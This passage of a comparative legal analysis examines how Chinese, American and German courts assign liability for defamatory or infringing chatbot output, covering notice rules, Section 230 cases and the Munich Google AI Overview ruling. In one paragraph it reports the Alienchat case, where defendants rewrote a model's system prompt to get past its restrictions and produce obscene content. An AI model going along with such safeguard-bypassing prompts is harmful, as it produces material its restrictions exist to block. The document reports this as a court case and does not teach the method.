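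Article 7, which covers generative AI providers and personality rights, distinguishes two situations. In the first, the model produces the infringing content by itself. The provider is liable for the resulting harm if the injured person notifies it and it fails to take prompt action, such as stopping the model from generating the content. The notice must include the person's real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement.

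In the second, a user maliciously induces the content, for instance with an infringing prompt, and is liable for it. If the provider has been notified and does not stop the output or block the relevant prompts, the injured person may claim against both the user and the provider under Article 1195 of the Civil Code.

Only the second rule cites Article 1195, perhaps because only that rule involves wrongdoing by a user. In the first rule, the SPC extends the notice rule by analogy. According to Jiang, the drafters considered infringement by generative AI similar enough to ordinary online infringement to justify this. The first rule resembles Xu Wei's proposal to adapt the notice rule to chatbots, although Xu thought no analogy was needed. Sun explains that infringing output is not stored at a web address before the model generates it, so the notice need not contain a link, and the remedy is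 to prevent generation rather than delete a page.

In remarks carried by 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), Zhou Jiahai, who heads the SPC's research office, explained why the court does not require review in advance. He said a model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. Providers cannot know every prompt beforehand, and there is too much output for them to predict, check and intercept each item. Once notified, however, Zhou said they can and should act.

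In copyright cases, courts apply a separate test that weighs the type of AI service, the characteristics of the industry, the source of the training data, each party's involvement, the precautions taken and the profits made, as Liu Xinyuan summarises in *以人为本智能向善* (2026). They then divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. Several of these factors overlap with those in the Hangzhou Ultraman ruling. Li Jian, the head of the SPC's intellectual property division, said that AI generation alone does not exempt anyone from copyright liability. According to Cheng Zijiao's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), he wants liability to match a party's control and duty of care. The Opinions do not settle whether training on copyrighted works is fair use or whether AI output can itself be protected.

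They also address how hard it is for injured people to get evidence. Sun explains that if a party holds electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may accept what the other side alleges about it. The Renmin group had proposed something similar for prompts and generation logs. Such a rule could matter more to claimants than the choice of legal category, since the provider normally holds the only record of how its model produced an answer.

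The Opinions rank below statutes and formal judicial interpretations. A formal judicial interpretation is binding, and judges may cite it as the legal basis for a decision. Jiang reports that a member of the SPC's adjudication committee, the court's top decision-making body, called the Opinions a "normative document". Judges can draw on them in their reasoning but must base the judgment on the Civil Code or another law. In practice, lower courts will probably follow the Opinions because higher courts hear appeals from their decisions.

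### Can a provider be at fault before notice?

Article 7 makes a provider liable if it ignores a proper notice, but does not state that this is the only ground for liability. Zhou's explanation suggests that notice will be the usual route to liability. The adjudication committee nevertheless insisted that companies cannot profit without bearing responsibility, and according to the headline of Jiang's article, technology is no "exemption card". The committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers infringement that an intermediary knew or should have known about. Chinese lawyers call this the "red flag" rule because it applies to infringement too obvious to miss.

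Article 1197, like Article 1195, would apply to someone who repeatedly uses a chatbot to defame a neighbour, but not to Zhang's innocent question in Cheng's example. In that case, a claimant would have to rely on the ordinary fault rule in Article 3 and argue that the provider should have taken better precautions before anyone complained. A court could accept this argument without requiring the provider to check every answer. It might ask, for example, whether a search assistant had any safeguard against confusing people who share a name when a question concerns crime.

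The Baidu case doesn't settle the point. Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter on 27 September 2024, three days before the search that produced the false sentence, and complained through several other channels. Baidu therefore knew that its service was linking his name to crime, even if nobody had yet reported that exact answer. The courts found fault in the way Baidu had combined the text and photograph, which suggests liability for the first output, but Li had already complained. Under the Opinions, a future defendant could argue that a person who gave no warning has no claim. That argument would be hard to reconcile with Article 3, under which courts are to consider what the provider did to prevent harm.

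### Where the producer label appears

The Opinions' preamble names eight statutes as their basis, including the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Cybersecurity Law, but not the Interim Measures. Neither Article 3 nor Article 7 mentions producer responsibility, and the SPC's published explanations rely on the analogy with online intermediaries. This is consistent with Xiong's objection that courts cannot decide a private dispute by a regulator's label. Courts can still use the Measures as evidence of what a careful provider does, as happened in Guangzhou.

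Criminal courts have gone further in treating the people behind a chatbot as makers of its output, though in an unusual case. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, ruling on an appeal, convicted two people behind Alienchat, an AI companion app, of producing and distributing obscene material for profit. The lower court had convicted them only of producing it. The appeal court added distribution but left their prison sentences unchanged, at four years and eighteen months respectively. The defendants had connected the app to a foreign language model and rewritten its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a model's answers, to get round its restrictions. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them as obscene, according to Xu Shaoda's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Because the defendants intended the model to write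 such content, the conviction offers little guidance on whether a company is liable when its model defames someone by mistake.

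## How does the rule compare with platform liability in the United States and the European Union?

American and European intermediary rules, like China's notice rule, protect a service from liability for content that someone else supplied, such as a libel that a member posts on a forum. In the United States, a service generally keeps this protection after receiving a complaint, but in the European Union and China, a host that ignores a valid complaint can lose it.

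The "someone else" is harder to identify with a chatbot. The user writes a prompt, many authors wrote the training data, and a search assistant may draw on web pages, but the provider runs the model that composes the answer. Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, in a Yale Law Journal essay summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, map legal theories that attribute an output to the tool, the user or the developer. They argue that each theory favours different social values, so the choice cannot rest on the technology alone. China's Article 9 settles the question for regulatory purposes by calling the provider a producer, while American and European courts have had to work from statutes written mainly for hosts.

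### Section 230 and AI outputs

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Unlike China's similarly named "network information content producer", the term limits an immunity and imposes no duties of its own.

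Because of the words "in part", a user and a company can both be content providers for the same material. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case about LiveRamp, a data company whose marketplace offered dossiers on individuals. The court treated LiveRamp as a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers. A chatbot's answer is similar in that the company's own system puts it together.

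Some lawyers nevertheless think the immunity covers chatbots. Louis Shaheen, whose article The Regulatory Review also summarises, reasons that their outputs come from users' prompts and other third-party input. Shaheen considers this result harmful and would protect only companies that take preventive measures. Veronica Arias argues that the company cannot be the speaker because all the content ultimately comes from third parties, even though developers train the models. Courts have also long read Section 230 broadly, and the data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that they would keep extending it as far as possible.

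Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not protect AI companies. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recounts that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing, on the grounds that a model that writes poetry or polemics does more than select and digest content. In Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, Krista Baughman, a lawyer who is suing Google over AI output, argues that immunity should fail if a false claim existed nowhere before the chatbot made it. She answers the argument that chatbot output comes from training data with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have met elsewhere, and this does not excuse them from libel.

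The case against immunity seems stronger when a model invents an accusation. If no user or website made the claim, the victim has no other content provider to sue. Immunity is easier to defend when the model copies a false sentence from a web page or repeats what the user told it to write.

### Recent American rulings and bills

One of the most detailed rulings, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements rather than a chatbot. Investors said that fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram had drawn them into a scheme to inflate a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into new text and images. In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at the pleading stage, where courts take the plaintiff's allegations as true. He reasoned that Meta had created the generated language,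 even though the scammers had supplied the inspiration. On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads.

Goldman (2026) writes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 immunity does not cover anything new that a model writes, but may still cover verbatim copying. The judge also rejected the argument that Meta knew nothing about the ads because software had reviewed them. Goldman finds this reasoning superficial because the judge did not examine when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. The same question would arise in a chatbot case, because employees do not read most answers before users do.

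The investors still lost, because their allegation that Meta had helped to write the ads defeated their own claim as well as Meta's immunity. In June the judge held that, if that allegation was true, the suit was about false statements that led people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July.

The *Bouck* ruling does not remove protection from every use of AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 decision, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which the same federal district court let a company keep its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate other people's content. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still considered the status of AI-generated summaries an open question.

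A defamation case in the Delaware Superior Court, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), may soon test the point more directly. On 24 July, a judge refused to dismiss the suit, which a conservative activist brought over false statements by Google's AI. Volokh and Bambauer, discussing the case for the Hoover Institution, agree that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, but note that Delaware's pleading rules are unusually permissive. So the ruling is only weak evidence that Starbuck will win. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a wider trend of courts becoming more reluctant to apply the immunity, at least at the dismissal stage.

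Congress has not settled whether AI companies are liable for content their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to deny them immunity for such content, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, and Hawley has since argued for repealing Section 230 altogether. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. The Take It Down Act, which became law in 2025, imposes a notice duty, but only for intimate images published without consent.

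### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Even without immunity, an AI company can defeat a defamation claim under ordinary law. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint in an unrelated lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely answered that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia state court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial.

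The court first held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT carried warnings that it sometimes produced inaccurate information, and the journalist admitted he had not believed the accusation, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains. Walters also failed to prove fault. As a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, adds that he could not show even negligence, or recover any damages.

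None of these grounds depended on Section 230. The decision resembles the Hangzhou ruling on the chatbot's false university information, in which warnings and the lack of any proven loss also helped the provider. But the facts in *Walters* favoured the defendant, because the only reader knew the output was false. A court would face a harder case if a client had believed a chatbot's accusation and dismissed a lawyer because of it.

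### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's main rules for intermediaries are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation that has applied in full since February 2024. Article 6 exempts a host from liability for information it stores at a user's request. To qualify, the host must not actually know of the illegal content and, for damages claims, must not be aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that gains such knowledge or awareness keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove the content or disable access to it. Article 8 bars authorities from imposing any general obligation to monitor the information that intermediaries transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity.

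These provisions fit a user's video or post well but a chatbot's answer poorly, because the user supplies only the prompt and the service writes the answer. A provider that falls outside the Article 6 exemption is liable only if some other law makes it so, and for defamation that is normally the law of a member state. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, but it compensates for injury, property damage and lost data rather than damaged reputation.

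### What German courts have decided

German courts have begun to attribute AI output to the company behind it. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). In a reply on the social network X, Grok had listed the campaign group Campact among organisations that depended heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any state funding, and xAI offered no evidence that it did. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The court thought users would give the post extra weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

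That reasoning suits a branded public account better than a private chat, where nobody else sees the answer. It is also unclear whether the order is final, because *Campact v. XAI*, an entry in a database of AI cases, lists its status as unknown.

The Regional Court of Munich I followed in November with a copyright ruling in GEMA v. OpenAI. GEMA, a German collecting society for music rights, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce lyrics by nine well-known German authors in response to simple requests. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both the copy in the model and the copy in the answer were reproductions under copyright law. The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music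 copyright lawsuit*, the court's reasons were that OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the prompts were simple.

This closely resembles Cheng Xiao's argument that a provider shapes its outputs in advance. GEMA won an injunction, information and damages. However, the court rejected a separate personality-rights claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the lyricists, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the database entry *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

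A later ruling by the Munich court, LG München I (2026), applies the idea to reputation and directly addresses the DSA. When users typed the name of a publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, generated text above the search results, then answered "yes" and described subscription traps and changing business names. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

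In May 2026 the court held that the overview was Google's own statement. It gave several reasons:

- The text had its own wording and structure, and offered advice on what to do.
- It made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could check an overview against the sources.
- People could still use the internet without AI Overviews, so the usual reason for sparing search engines did not apply.

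The court therefore refused the hosting exemption. It added that limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would leave the publisher without adequate protection. The publisher could not sue the websites for the accusation because they had never made it. Google argued that users could follow the links and check, but the court replied that being able to check a false statement does not normally excuse it. The injunction did not depend on fault, and it did not award damages. Google planned to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

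Four days later another court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a narrower view of Google's role. A company in a perfume group had objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its branded scents and linked to sellers. The court rejected the trade mark claim because Google had neither steered the text nor appeared to use the brands in its own commercial communication. In the court's view, Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

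The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that models, prompts, users and outside sources together produce the outputs, and that treating every answer as the provider's statement would encourage excessive filtering. The worry is reasonable, but the Berlin case gives it limited support. The legal test there concerned trade mark use, and, as SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) points out, the answers largely stayed within what the linked results contained. In the Munich case, by contrast, the overview invented the connection that caused the harm.

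### A false fraud conviction in three legal systems

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a lawyer they might hire. The chatbot falsely answers that she was once convicted of fraud, a claim that appears on no website. The user believes the answer and hires someone else. The lawyer finds out and sends the provider proof that she has no conviction.

China's internet regulator treats the provider as a content producer, but that does not decide her claim. Under the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, if the provider fails to act promptly on a proper notice, she can recover for the harm that follows. To recover for the client she lost before complaining, she would probably have to prove under the ordinary fault rule that the provider's precautions were inadequate. The regulator could order the provider to correct its service whether or not she sued.

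An American court would probably treat the provider as at least a partial creator of the accusation, so Section 230 would not protect it. The lawyer would then have to prove that the user reasonably understood the answer as fact, that it was false and that the provider was at fault. A private person normally has to prove only negligence, but a well-known lawyer might count as a public figure and have to prove actual malice. Her case would be stronger than Walters's because the user believed the answer and she lost a client, but the provider would still point to its warnings.

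If Section 230 applied, her complaint would change little, because American courts have upheld the immunity even for services that knew of a libel. Without immunity, the complaint would be evidence of fault if the chatbot later repeated the accusation. No general federal rule would require the provider to correct the answer by a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive business practices, such as exaggerating a chatbot's accuracy, without a private claimant, but it does not enforce defamation law.

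In Germany, under the Munich court's reasoning, the accusation would count as the provider's own statement, and the provider would have to show that it was true. The woman accused would not need to prove fault to obtain an order barring the provider from repeating it, though damages would require fault. The court left open whether a provider must check an answer before anyone complains. Once she had complained, the provider would have to compare the answer with its sources, even if the error was not obvious.

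Correcting the answer might not end a German case. Google's overview had changed by the time of the Munich ruling, and the newer text included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still issued the injunction, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out a repeat. Under the Chinese court's notice rule, by contrast, a provider avoids liability if it acts promptly after notice. The lawyer might also have rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which did not help the publisher because it protects only natural persons. Data protection authorities can investigate inaccurate personal data on their own initiative.

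For this kind of mistake, the Munich court in Germany treats the provider more like an ordinary publisher than China's top court does, even though only China calls the provider a content producer.

### Politically banned content

The Chinese label has a clearer effect on content that injures nobody in particular. Even if nobody can claim damages over an answer that incites subversion or separatism, the provider must still suppress it. The regulator does not have to show that a user believed the answer or that it caused a loss. The Hangzhou court likewise set a stricter duty for prohibited content than for accuracy.

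A provider could meet the first duty and still wrong the lawyer, because filters for banned political subjects do not check whether a named person has a criminal record. Compensating her, in turn, would not satisfy a regulator concerned about subversive output.

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from banning most political speech, and losing Section 230 immunity does not create a duty to suppress it. European states prohibit some political expression. Germany, for example, makes Holocaust denial a crime. The DSA sets procedures for handling illegal content, but its Article 8 rules out a general duty on intermediaries to search for it. If AI output is the provider's own content, as the Munich court held, Article 8 may protect the provider less, because it concerns information that an intermediary transmits or stores. Even then, the provider would not face a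 list of political prohibitions like China's.

| | China | United States | European Union (German law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the false accusation | Provider is a producer for regulators; courts apply a notice rule by analogy | Probably the provider, at least in part | Provider, on the Munich court's reasoning |
| What the lawyer must prove | Harm to reputation, and failure to act after notice or other fault | Falsity, a reader who could reasonably take it as fact, and fault | Harm to reputation; fault only for damages. Provider must prove truth |
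| Effect of notice | Provider must act promptly or pay for resulting harm | None if immunity applies; otherwise evidence of fault | Provider must check the answer; correcting it may not prevent an injunction |
| Regulator acting without a victim | Yes, over the output itself | Only on other grounds, such as deceptive business practices | Yes, over inaccurate personal data |
| Duty to suppress politically banned content | Broad, and owed to the state | No general duty | Limited to content that law makes illegal; no general monitoring by intermediaries |
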